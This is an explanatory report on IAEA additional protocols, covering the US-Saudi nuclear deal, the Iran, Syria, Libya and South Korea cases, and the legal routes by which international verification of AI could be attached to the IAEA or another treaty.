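Opponents reply that accepting a protocol is voluntary, and the foreword supports them, since nothing in it requires a state to sign. Supporters can argue that Article III of the NPT requires a safeguards agreement in accordance with "the Agency's safeguards system", so if that system now includes the protocol, states must accept it too. But the Board could then add to the obligations of every party to the NPT by approving a new model, a power that Brazil and others made sure in 1995 it would not have.

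The dispute came up again at the NPT review conference in New York in the spring of 2026. *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) collects the drafts. The first draft called concluding a protocol a "sovereign decision" and then described the two instruments together as "the enhanced verification standard for that State". The words "for that State" limited the claim to a state that already had both, which is less than the European Union asks for. Even so, the sentence was gone by the second revision. The later drafts called the decision "voluntary" as well as sovereign, and encouraged states without a protocol to conclude one as soon as possible.

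The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, mainly because of a paragraph on Iran. The drafts are therefore not binding, but they show how much the holdouts could keep out of a text that needs consensus. The commentary published with them calls the loss of the sentence regrettable and argues that the combination is the NPT standard.

The Agency will not draw the broader conclusion for a state without an additional protocol, but a state that has only a comprehensive safeguards agreement is still meeting its legal obligations.

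### The Saudi arrangement

On 22 July 2026 President Donald Trump announced that the United States and Saudi Arabia had completed an agreement on civil nuclear cooperation. American law requires such an agreement, known as a 123 agreement after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, before American companies can export reactors or fuel. Congress reviews these agreements. The deal would let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium without requiring it to accept an additional protocol.

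Saudi Arabia has little nuclear industry so far. Its one research reactor, which Argentina built, has not yet been fuelled, and the kingdom has asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two power reactors. But in 2023 its energy minister said it planned to develop the entire nuclear fuel cycle, although international surveys had found its known uranium deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) reports both statements. It accuses the Trump administration of rejecting non-proliferation standards that both American parties had long supported, and warns that the kingdom could obtain sensitive technology without adequate verification.

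Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, answered these critics at a press conference on 7 September. He called a protocol the "ideal setup" but said that Saudi Arabia was preparing to go beyond its comprehensive agreement (Murphy, 2026, *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*). He said the Agency would have powers "very, very similar" to those in a protocol for enrichment, reprocessing and uranium conversion, the step before enrichment, but did not give details.

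In November, Reuters saw the inspection text that had gone to the Agency for the Board's approval, and its account appears in the Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Under the text, Saudi Arabia may enrich and reprocess only on a "covered site", and must let inspectors into any place on such a site if the Agency gives at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours if its inspectors are already there.

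Those periods are the same as the model protocol's for places on a nuclear site, so Grossi's comparison holds up fairly well there. But the text leaves out the protocol's access to undeclared locations. In Arvania, the invented country with a secret workshop 40 kilometres from its reactor, inspectors with the Saudi terms could enter any building around the reactor at two hours' notice but would have no right to visit the workshop. They would have to request a special inspection, the kind of inspection North Korea refused in 1993.

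On 18 November, Grossi defended the result as "very satisfactory" for this particular agreement. He accepted that a protocol provides more access and said that Saudi Arabia might conclude one later. Al-Monitor's *US Saudi nuclear agreement 'satisfactory'* (2026) quotes him as saying that once the kingdom starts developing nuclear power, "we will be there". The case for his view is that the Agency cannot force a protocol on anyone, and that firm rights at an enrichment plant are better than ordinary inspection alone. Reuters noted that he is also running for UN Secretary-General and needs the United States and the other permanent members of the Security Council to support him, or at least not block him.

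The critics' strongest point is that the United States could have demanded a protocol. It had made one a condition for the Emirates in 2009, and Saudi Arabia wanted American technology. But Riyadh could also choose among companies from four other countries, and a stricter American offer might have led it to pick a supplier that asked for less. When Grossi spoke, Congress had not approved the Saudi agreement. The American deal with the Emirates also lets them seek new terms if Washington gives better ones to another non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East, so they could now ask to be released from their promise not to enrich uranium.

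## Has the protocol exposed hidden programmes, and what happens when a state stops applying it?

In the best-known cases since 1997, the first sign of hidden nuclear work came from spies, exiles or the government itself. The protocol mattered afterwards, when the Agency had to establish whether the information was true and whether there was more hidden work. This record only partly supports critics of the Saudi agreement, who assume that a protocol would help inspectors find a secret workshop.

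| Case | Protocol at the time | First sign | What the protocol added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's Natanz and Arak plants, 2002 | None | An Iranian opposition group | Nothing until Iran signed a year later |
| Libya, 2003 | None | Western intelligence | Terms for checking what Libya gave up |
| South Korea, 2004 | In force for six months | The government's own disclosure | A duty to declare research, which prompted the disclosure |
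| Syria, 2007 | None | Intelligence, then an Israeli air raid | Nothing |
| Iran's older sites, 2018–20 | Iran was applying it provisionally | Documents that Israel took from Tehran | Access and samples that revealed uranium |

### South Korea

South Korea brought its protocol into force in February 2004. That August, as its first expanded declaration fell due, the government told the Agency about unreported experiments in which scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They made only about 200 milligrams, enriched to roughly 10 per cent uranium-235 on average and up to 77 per cent in some of the material. South Korea also acknowledged that scientists in Seoul had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in the early 1980s, and that others had made some 150 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal.

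All this work involved nuclear material, so the comprehensive safeguards agreement already required South Korea to report it. But the protocol made officials ask their laboratories for a full list of fuel-cycle research. It also made it riskier not to report such work, because inspectors could now visit those laboratories at a day's notice. Before the protocol took effect, South Korea had turned down a request to see the institute's laser work.

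Ordinary safeguards also helped. Inspectors had taken wipe samples in Seoul in the late 1990s that contained traces of plutonium, and were already asking about the traces. This sampling was one of the Part 1 measures, which did not require a protocol.

In November 2004 the Board expressed serious concern but made no formal finding of non-compliance, citing the small quantities and South Korea's cooperation. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. This is the clearest case of the protocol exposing hidden work, but the government no longer had a programme to protect.

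### Libya and Syria

Libya bought centrifuges, uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges enrich) and drawings of a nuclear weapon from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. Inspectors had visited Libya's declared research reactor for two decades without detecting the purchases. Libya began secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003. In October the Western powers stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and on 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its weapons programmes.

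Libya then agreed to act as if a protocol were in force, and signed one in March 2004. This let inspectors see workshops as well as nuclear material, and trace the suppliers. The Board found Libya in non-compliance but reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only", as Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the Agency's safeguards department until 2005, recounts in *IAEA Safeguards* (2008). The Council welcomed Libya's decision and never passed a resolution against it.

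Syria had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol when Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in September 2007. In April 2008 the United States published intelligence that the building had been a nearly finished reactor of a North Korean type. By the time inspectors visited in June, Syria had cleared the rubble and built something else on the site. The inspectors still found particles of processed uranium, and in 2011 the Agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. The Board then reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

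A protocol might not have exposed the reactor before the raid. Inspectors would have needed a reason to ask about that building, and would have had to start by taking samples. If the reactor held no fuel, the samples might have been inconclusive, though a look inside would have been enough to identify it. A protocol would have helped more after the raid, when Syria refused to let the Agency visit three other places it thought were connected to the reactor. Without a protocol, the Agency could claim a right to enter them only through a special inspection, which it did not demand.

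In September 2025 the Agency reported that samples from one of those three places contained uranium particles, 18 years after the raid.

### Iran before the protocol

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group told the press about an underground plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. The Agency asked to visit in September, and Iran let inspectors in the following February. According to Goldschmidt, who took part, Iran then refused access to Kalaye Electric, a firm where the Agency suspected enrichment work. In March it opened part of the premises but claimed to have no keys to one workshop. It opened the rest in May and allowed environmental sampling only in August, after considerable building work.

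In May 2003 the Agency asked Iran about another site, Lashkar Ab'ad, after reading about it in open sources. It proved to be a pilot plant for enriching uranium with lasers, but Iran had moved the equipment out before inspectors arrived. Iran had no protocol during these months, so inspectors relied on its permission and on the old agreement. They still established much of what had happened there by taking samples and asking questions.

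### From signature to suspension, 2003–2021

In October 2003 Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would accept a protocol, hoping to keep its case away from the Security Council. It signed the protocol on 18 December and began applying it without ratifying it.

Arguments continued despite the new powers. In January 2005 the Agency wanted to see Parchin, an Iranian military site. Goldschmidt explains that it chose to negotiate a "visit", which let inspectors look around at once, because sample results under the protocol could take months. Iran let the inspectors choose one of four areas and five buildings within it, but restricted their use of cameras and kept them from interviewing some officials.

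In September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, and on 4 February 2006 it voted to report the case to the Security Council. Iran stopped applying the protocol that month. The Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment and imposed sanctions from December 2006. In the ten years it did not apply the protocol, Iran expanded its enrichment programme and built the Fordow plant, which Western intelligence services found before Iran disclosed it.

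The second period began under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 deal in which Iran limited its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. Iran started applying the protocol again on 16 January 2016 and agreed to seek parliamentary ratification within about eight years. The protocol sets a minimum notice period for access but no deadline for a state to grant it. The JCPOA filled that gap by requiring Iran and the other parties to settle any dispute over an undeclared site within 24 days.

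In 2018 the United States left the deal and restored its sanctions. The same year Israeli agents took a large archive of nuclear documents from Tehran, and Israel publicly named a warehouse at Turquzabad, near the capital. Inspectors sampled the warehouse in 2019 and found uranium particles that Iran had not declared. In January 2020 the Agency requested access to two more places. Iran objected that the requests rested on intelligence from a hostile state and concerned the distant past. After a Board resolution, it let inspectors in that summer, and samples from those places also contained uranium.

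This is the best evidence that the protocol works against a reluctant state. Israel's documents were only an allegation, but the samples gave the Agency physical evidence that it could put to Iran. Iran had cleared the places years earlier but failed to remove every trace.

The inquiry led to the Agency's assessment of 31 May 2025, which covered four undeclared locations. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* takes it as clear evidence that Iran broke its safeguards obligations, but not of a current secret programme. According to the Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, the inspectors judged that Iran may have moved nuclear material and equipment to an unknown place in late 2003 and early 2004. They did not find Iran's explanations technically credible. Iran signed the protocol and began to apply it in the same months. The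 timing may be a coincidence, since the United States had just invaded Iraq and inspectors were already in Iran. But it is also what one would expect if the prospect of wider access led officials to empty sites instead of declaring them.

Iran halted the protocol and its other JCPOA commitments on 23 February 2021. Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015), in its updated version, attributes the halt to an order from parliament after nearly three years of renewed American sanctions. The Agency lost:

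- the yearly updates to Iran's expanded declaration, and all complementary access;
- access to the workshops where Iran makes, assembles and tests centrifuges, which the JCPOA had added;
- early notice of new plants, under the modified code in Iran's subsidiary arrangements.

Inspectors could still count uranium at the declared enrichment plants, but centrifuges were harder to track. A state that makes them unobserved can install some in a small hidden plant, and the Agency now has no figure for how many Iran owns. Cameras filled part of this gap at first, with Iran holding the recordings, but Iran removed 27 of the cameras in June 2022.

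### Was Iran allowed to stop?

Iran signed the protocol but never ratified it. Under the general law of treaties, a state that has only signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose, but does not have to carry it out. Iran applied the protocol from 2003 to 2006 "voluntarily", as the IAEA puts it in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), so it could stop without breaking the protocol itself.

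In 2016 Iran began applying its protocol provisionally under Article 17 of the model, which lets a state declare that it will do so before the protocol enters into force. The International Law Commission, the United Nations' body of legal experts, concluded in 2021 that provisional application normally creates a binding duty. But a state can normally end that duty by giving notice that it does not intend to become a party, and Article 17 sets no minimum period.

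Iran never gave that notice. It argued instead that the JCPOA allowed it to stop meeting its commitments once sanctions returned. That argument is reasonable for the JCPOA, since the United States had withdrawn while inspectors were confirming Iran's compliance. It is weaker for the protocol, which is an agreement with the Agency, and the Agency had not broken any commitment. But Iran could have ended provisional application with a single letter, so its failure to give notice made little practical difference.

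In its June 2026 report, the IAEA describes Iran's failure to apply the modified code as contrary to its safeguards agreement, but its failure to apply the protocol as contrary only to Security Council and Board resolutions. The Board noted, in a passage quoted in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), that six Council resolutions from 2006 to 2010, which the JCPOA had set aside, applied again from 28 September 2025. The resolutions call on Iran to ratify the protocol promptly.

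If Iran had ratified the protocol in 2016, bringing it into force, stopping in 2021 would plainly have been a breach. The model has no withdrawal clause and lasts as long as the comprehensive agreement, which lasts as long as the state belongs to the NPT. A state that wants to leave a protocol in force must therefore either get the Agency's agreement or leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that justify leaving. It is doubtful that ratification would have restrained Iran, because in 2025 it suspended cooperation under the comprehensive agreement, which had been in force since 1974 and has no withdrawal clause of its own either.

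### The strikes and the loss of ordinary inspections

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance over the undeclared material. That day Iran told the Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the Agency arranged to inspect it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran on the morning of the planned inspection. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and by the end of the month the Agency had withdrawn its inspectors.

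Samples taken under the protocol contributed to the inquiry that led to the finding. In *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, Alvira (2026) writes that the finding seemed to start a serious escalation and that Iran accused the Director General of bias. Another government deciding whether to let inspectors sample an old site might conclude that cooperation is dangerous, even though Israel had surely planned its campaign long before the vote.

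The Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent when the attacks began, and inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of it. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent. Grossi has said that the stock would be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, but that this does not mean Iran has a weapon, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, an Associated Press report carried by Naharnet. Inspectors should normally check such material every month.

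On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. Iran then proposed that the Agency seek approval for each inspection of an undamaged plant. The Agency replied that nothing allowed a state to suspend its safeguards agreement. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an arrangement in Cairo for restarting inspections. The next day the IAEA (2025) called the June break in inspections the first complete one since Iran's agreement took effect. In November the IAEA (2025) told the Board that inspectors had returned to almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, but not to any of the bombed ones. When the Board passed a resolution on 20 November demanding fuller reports on the uranium, Iran declared the Cairo arrangement over.

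The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, attacking the sites of some nuclear facilities among other targets, and inspections stopped once more. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war, and the Agency expected its inspectors to return, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). President Trump announced that Iran had accepted inspections far into the future, but Tehran replied that it had made no decision, Sim reported the same week in *Trump touts Iran inspection deal as Tehran disputes terms* (2026).

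On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto any action and joined Iran in a statement denying that the referral had any legal basis. At a Council meeting in October, Grossi said Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

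In its report of 13 November the Agency wrote that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. It also asked for "incremental steps" to let inspectors return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the Agency still did not know where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant lies in a tunnel complex that was among the targets in 2025. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026), reporting from that month's Board meeting, said the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

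Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, says that blaming Iran for the break reverses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran told the Agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under American threats, but that it would resume its obligations when conditions allowed. It has a real grievance, because inspectors learn the layout of plants that other states then bomb, and the IAEA General Conference has long held that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law. The danger explains why nobody can safely enter a ruined tunnel, but it explains much less well why Iran has sent no report on the uranium, since a report would require no visit.

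Iran may yet leave the NPT. On 23 November, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported that Iran's parliament had several withdrawal bills ready and was waiting for a decision from the leadership.

### Does it matter that the guilty can refuse?

Critics say the protocol gives inspectors new rights in states such as Canada and Japan but not in the states where they need them. A government with a secret programme can decline to sign, as Syria did, or stop applying the protocol when inspectors' questions become awkward, as Iran did twice.

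Supporters reply that refusing the protocol is a warning sign, and that the Agency can save effort in cooperative states and use it elsewhere. The Agency does save effort, because it can carry out fewer routine inspections in states where it has drawn the broader conclusion. But not having signed is a weak warning sign on its own. Of the 45 states that had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in force in June 2025, the Board has found only Iran and Syria in non-compliance. Most of the others are short of officials or object on political grounds.

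Stopping is a much stronger signal. Iran appears to be the only state that has applied a protocol and then given it up, and governments noticed at once in both 2006 and 2021. But the signal is useful only if somebody can act on it, and the Agency cannot impose penalties itself, the Security Council was divided, and the negotiations of 2021 and 2022 failed. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran, and as a result inspectors lost most of what they still knew about its uranium.

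These cases also don't show how well the protocol deters hidden programmes. If a government dropped the idea of a hidden centrifuge plant because inspectors might sample the building, outsiders would never know. No publicly known weapons programme has begun in a state with a protocol in force. That could be because the protocol deters them, because governments sign only when they have nothing left to hide, as South Africa did, or because a programme remains undiscovered.

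Comparing cases cannot separate these explanations, because states choose whether to join. A fair test would need states that were forced to accept a protocol regardless of their intentions, and governments have never agreed to impose one on any state.

### Goldschmidt's plan to make stronger powers compulsory

Goldschmidt proposed making wider inspections compulsory for states that had already broken the rules. He wanted the Security Council to adopt a standing resolution that named no country. If the Agency later reported a state in non-compliance and asked for more powers, the Council would immediately order that state, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, to accept a "temporary complementary protocol".

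His text went well beyond the ordinary protocol. Inspectors could interview scientists and record the conversations, see original documents and, from the first visit, look around any place they named. The state would have 24 hours to answer questions or give access. It would have to account for relevant research and imports since it joined the NPT, and it could not reject experienced inspectors without giving reasons. The powers would lapse once the Board was satisfied that no issues remained.

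If the Director General could not report full cooperation within 60 days, the Council would order the state to suspend enrichment and reprocessing. If it still refused, every country would have to stop supplying it with arms. Goldschmidt chose this sanction because it would not harm the population. He thought that with such a resolution in place, the Board would probably have reported Iran in November 2003, when it had no working centrifuge plant at Natanz and seemed ready to negotiate, instead of in February 2006.

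The Council never adopted the plan. Its permanent members had little reason to promise in advance how they would treat a future offender that might be a friend or a customer. Goldschmidt saw that states break the rules in the hope that one of the five will protect them, but his draft did not fully solve this. Under it the Council "shall forthwith adopt" a further resolution in each case, and any permanent member could still veto that resolution, although a standing resolution could make a veto more embarrassing.

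Automatic consequences could also make the Board more reluctant to make formal findings. It avoided one against South Korea and softened its report on Libya, which it could do because it controlled what followed. If a finding led automatically to interviews, deadlines and an arms embargo, some members would probably vote against findings they now accept.

The powers Goldschmidt proposed might well have spared inspectors months of delay in Iran in 2003, when the government still wanted to avoid referral to the Security Council. They would be harder to enforce on a state that had decided to refuse. The Council's resolutions on Iran had already made the Board's demands for extra transparency binding, and Iran did not comply. Binding orders did get inspectors into Iraq in 1991, but Iraq had just lost a war.

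## Could AI verification be attached to the IAEA in the same way under international law?

The additional protocol relied on the Statute, which already let the Agency check a state's nuclear activities at that state's request, and on the safeguards agreements that most states already had and a protocol could extend. An AI protocol would also need a task within the Agency's powers under the Statute and an agreement to attach to. Those powers cover some uses of AI in the nuclear industry but probably not AI in general, and no existing agreement contains limits on AI that inspectors could check.

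### Why the Agency can't simply take on new work

States have a general legal capacity to act, but an international organisation has only the powers its members gave it for particular purposes. Lawyers call this the principle of speciality. A leading example is the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons*, which carries great weight but does not bind states.

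In 1993 the assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the Court whether a state that used nuclear weapons would break international law, in view of their effects on health and the environment. The Court declined to answer because the question lay outside the WHO's work. The WHO's constitution lists 22 functions, and none concerns the legality of dangerous activities. The WHO could study what a nuclear explosion does to people and plan for the casualties, but that work would be the same whether or not the explosion was lawful.

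The WHO made a serious argument that no health service could cope with even one nuclear explosion, so prevention was the only real treatment, and its assembly thought that prevention required clarity about the law. The Court replied that the WHO could take only those preventive steps that fell within its functions. The judges reasoned that the idea of a specialised agency would mean very little if an agency could rule on a weapon's legality merely by showing that the weapon affected its objectives. On the same day they did answer a similar question from the UN General Assembly, which has a much wider remit.

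People who want the IAEA to inspect AI could argue that the Agency has to check AI as well because AI might help a government design a bomb. This is close to the argument that failed in 1996. AI may affect the Agency's objectives, but that doesn't mean governments gave the Agency the job of controlling it.

Neither a vote nor the consent of individual states would solve the problem. The WHO's assembly had passed its request by the required majority, but the International Court of Justice held that correct procedure cannot make up for a lack of power. Under Article III.D of the Statute, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, the Agency's agreements with states must themselves conform to the Statute. Even if the Board approved a model AI protocol and fifty governments signed it, lawyers could still argue that the Agency had no authority to carry it out.

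In its 1996 opinion, the Court said that disarmament belongs to the United Nations itself and lies outside the competence of specialised agencies such as the WHO. This part of the opinion does not apply to the IAEA, which is not a specialised agency. The IAEA reports to the General Assembly and, when appropriate, to the Security Council, and its Statute requires it to follow UN policies that promote "safeguarded worldwide disarmament". Arms control is therefore a natural task for the Agency, but this requirement governs how it carries out its existing functions and does not give it new ones.

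### Could the power be implied?

An organisation can also have powers that are not stated in its founding treaty. The main authority is the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). After a series of attacks on UN staff, the General Assembly asked whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for such injuries. The UN Charter had no provision on this. The judges held that the UN had this power "by necessary implication", because it had to send people to dangerous places and could not protect them properly if 58 or more foreign ministries had to act together on each claim.

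The International Court of Justice (1962) went further after several members refused to pay for UN forces in the Middle East and the Congo. It held that UN action that suits one of the organization's stated purposes is presumed to be within its powers. It also observed that the UN has no procedure for testing whether its organs' decisions are valid, so each organ must at first judge its own jurisdiction.

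Both opinions help the Agency only where AI bears directly on its nuclear work. If the operator of an enrichment plant used AI to keep the plant's uranium accounts and sort its camera footage, inspectors could not rely on the accounts or the footage without testing the software, so a power to test it seems a fair implication. But the Agency does not need to count the chips in an unrelated data centre for any of its present duties.

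The 1962 presumption would still help the Board in practice, because the Board would decide first and objectors would have to show that it was wrong. A member could take the dispute to the International Court of Justice under Article XVII of the Statute. The member could also refuse to pay its share of the cost, and it would have a respectable legal reason, since the Court accepted that spending outside an organisation's purposes is not an expense of the organisation.

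### "In the field of atomic energy"

At a state's request, the Agency may apply safeguards to any of that state's activities "in the field of atomic energy". Whether this phrase covers an AI system depends on where the system is and what it does.

**AI inside nuclear facilities.** This is the easiest case, because running a reactor is plainly an activity in the field of atomic energy, whether a person or a program controls it. The Statute also lets the Agency set nuclear safety standards and apply them at a state's request. A protocol could therefore require a state to declare any AI that controls a reactor or handles nuclear accounts, and let inspectors test it. The principle of speciality supports this, because an organisation may use its powers to their full extent within its own field unless its founding treaty restricts them. A state with an additional protocol must already declare research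 to develop an enrichment process, and this should apply even if its engineers use an AI model.

Suppose Arvania, the invented country from earlier sections, builds a power reactor and sells all the electricity to a data centre next door. The reactor is a nuclear activity, but the data centre is only a customer, as an aluminium smelter would be. If Arvania drew the boundary of its nuclear site around both buildings, inspectors acting under an additional protocol could enter the data centre, but only to check for undeclared nuclear material or activity, and they could not ask what the chips were computing.

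One other possible basis is the Agency's duty under the Statute to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its assistance for any military purpose. If it had helped Arvania to obtain the reactor, or had supplied computers to a nuclear research institute, it could plausibly ask whether the reactor or computers now served a military AI project. But this would cover very few of the world's computers and no dangerous civilian AI.

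AI models in general are almost certainly outside the Agency's field. The Agency supports cancer treatment and the release of sterilised insects to control pests because both use radiation. A model that writes software has no such connection to atomic energy, even if it is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon.

### The missing base agreement

A protocol also needs an existing agreement to attach to. At Committee 24's January 1997 session, the Secretariat said that a state without a safeguards agreement could not conclude a protocol, because the protocol would not be a stand-alone legal instrument. The *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* records no dissent. Spain had earlier said the committee needed to decide whether to write a free-standing agreement, but nobody proposed one. The IAEA still describes the protocol as "not a stand-alone agreement".

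The additional protocol only gives inspectors better ways to check promises that states had already made about nuclear material. The Agency applies safeguards in some 190 states, but no state has promised in a safeguards agreement to limit the size of its AI models or to report how it trains them. An AI protocol would have to create the rules as well as the inspections, so it would in effect be a new treaty.

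Attaching AI verification to nuclear agreements would also create problems. A protocol lasts as long as its base agreement, so a state that left the NPT could end its AI inspections at the same time. If the base agreement's rules on non-compliance applied, a dispute over computer records could go to the Board and then the Security Council, as a case of missing uranium could. The base agreements are also weakest in the United States and China, where much of the AI industry is, because both have only voluntary offers for selected civilian nuclear plants.

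### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The most obvious non-nuclear candidate for a base treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member states, opened it for signature in September 2024.

The convention had 21 signatories by October 2026: the European Union and 20 states, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not China or India (Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Only the European Union has ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), which lists treaty actions up to 9 November, shows no further ratification.

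The convention takes effect at least three months after five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Union is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. If four states, including at least three Council members, also ratified, the last of them in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

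The convention's verification provisions are modest. Each party reports to a conference of the parties on how it is carrying out the convention, with the first report due within two years of joining. Each also sets up or designates national oversight bodies. The convention provides for no international inspectors and gives no outsider the right to enter a company or data centre. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

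Parties may also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's main obligations to them directly, the European Union will rely on its own AI Act, and Ukraine promised other appropriate measures. Inspectors working under a protocol would therefore have to check companies against different duties in different countries.

The Council of Europe often adds protocols to its conventions, so the legal form would be no problem. In November 2026, for example, the Netherlands signed the fourth additional protocol to the European Convention on Extradition. A protocol on AI inspections would be lawful if enough governments wanted one, but it would serve a convention about human rights and democracy. Limits on computing power or dangerous capabilities would need new commitments.

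The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties include the United States, China, Russia and India, is another possible base for verifying AI in weapons. Governments designed it as a short framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, and they have discussed autonomous weapons under it since 2014. But the convention has no inspection system, its parties normally act by consensus, and a protocol under it could hardly cover a commercial AI model.

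### How the torture convention gained inspectors

The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture is a useful precedent because it added strong inspection powers to a treaty that had weak ones. The 1984 convention bans torture and requires parties to report to a committee of experts. If the committee receives reliable evidence that a state practises torture systematically, it can open an inquiry, but its members may visit only with that state's agreement. A state can also reject the inquiry procedure when it joins. The committee's position is much like the IAEA's with special inspections, since both need grounds for suspicion and then the state's agreement.

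Costa Rica proposed a protocol on preventive visits in 1980, before governments had finished the Convention against Torture. A UN working group negotiated the text from 1992 to 2002. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2002 by 127 votes to 4, with 42 abstentions. The United States voted against it but could not stop other governments from going ahead. The protocol came into force in June 2006, after 20 states had ratified it. More than 90 states have now joined, out of more than 170 that belong to the convention.

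Only parties to the convention can ratify the protocol. States that ratify it agree in advance to visits from an international subcommittee, whose members may visit any place where the authorities hold people, without evidence of wrongdoing, and interview detainees in private. A state may object to a particular visit only on urgent grounds that temporarily prevent it, such as national defence or serious disorder. Each state must also create or designate a national body to make its own regular visits, so the system can reach far more prisons than a small international team could.

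Governments did not have to amend the convention or ask whether an existing organisation had the power to inspect prisons, because the protocol set up its own inspectors. This avoids the legal problem the IAEA would face.

The protocol has still had trouble with access. In October 2022 the subcommittee suspended a visit to Australia after authorities in New South Wales and Queensland kept its members out of some places, and in February 2023 it ended the visit. The national government had ratified the protocol, but the states controlled access to those places. AI inspectors could face a similar problem, because private companies own most of the large data centres.

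The comparison is also limited because no international rule on AI is comparable to the ban on torture, and a protocol about inspection would not create one. The ban was clear and had been in force for almost 20 years when the torture protocol took effect, so governments knew what the visitors were looking for.

### Five routes

| Route | Whose consent it needs | Legal risk | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
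| AI protocol to nuclear safeguards agreements | The Board, then each state | Low for AI in nuclear facilities, high for other AI | A year or two for a model text, then decades to spread |
| Separate AI treaty naming the IAEA as verifier | The treaty's parties, and the Agency | Considerable, unless members first amend the Statute | Several years |
| Statute amendment | Two-thirds of the votes cast at the General Conference, then acceptance by two-thirds of members | Very low | Possibly decades |
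| Optional protocol to a treaty outside the nuclear field | Enough governments to adopt the text, then each state | Low, if the treaty contains suitable rules | More than ten years in the case of torture |
| New body with its own base agreement | The founding states | Very low | A few years, if the founders agree |

Amending the Statute could clearly establish AI as part of the Agency's work. But the amendment to enlarge the Board has been waiting for enough acceptances since 1999, and one on AI would probably be more controversial. Even if an AI amendment took effect, the Agency would still need an agreement with each state before it could inspect anything there.

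A new body would avoid both problems, since its founders could write its purposes to fit the job. They could copy the IAEA's design by adopting a broad founding statute, concluding a basic agreement with each state and adding protocols as the technology changed. Bringing such a statute into force need not take long. Governments approved the IAEA's statute in October 1956 and it took effect in July 1957, although several years of talks had come first. A new body could also start with few members, since Brazil and Argentina created their joint nuclear inspection agency by themselves.

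### Could an AI treaty give the job to the IAEA?

The hardest legal question is whether governments could write a separate AI treaty and name the Agency as its inspector. The NPT similarly tasked the Agency in 1968 with verifying its parties' promises, but that task was nuclear and the Agency's Statute already covered it.

The best argument for this route comes from the wording of Article III.A.5. It allows the Agency to apply safeguards to "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement" at the parties' request, or to a single state's activities in the field of atomic energy at that state's request. The phrase about atomic energy appears only in the second case. Read literally, the clause would let the parties to any treaty, including one on AI, ask the Agency for safeguards.

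This reading is probably wrong. The rest of the article concerns atomic energy, as do the objectives in Article II, and the rules of treaty interpretation require words to be read in context. The next paragraph of the Statute uses the same wording pattern for safety standards. Read just as literally, it would let two countries ask the Agency to apply its standards to a shared railway, which nobody can have intended in 1956. The Statute's safeguards also exist to prevent military use, whereas an AI treaty might mainly address accidents, crime or loss of control.

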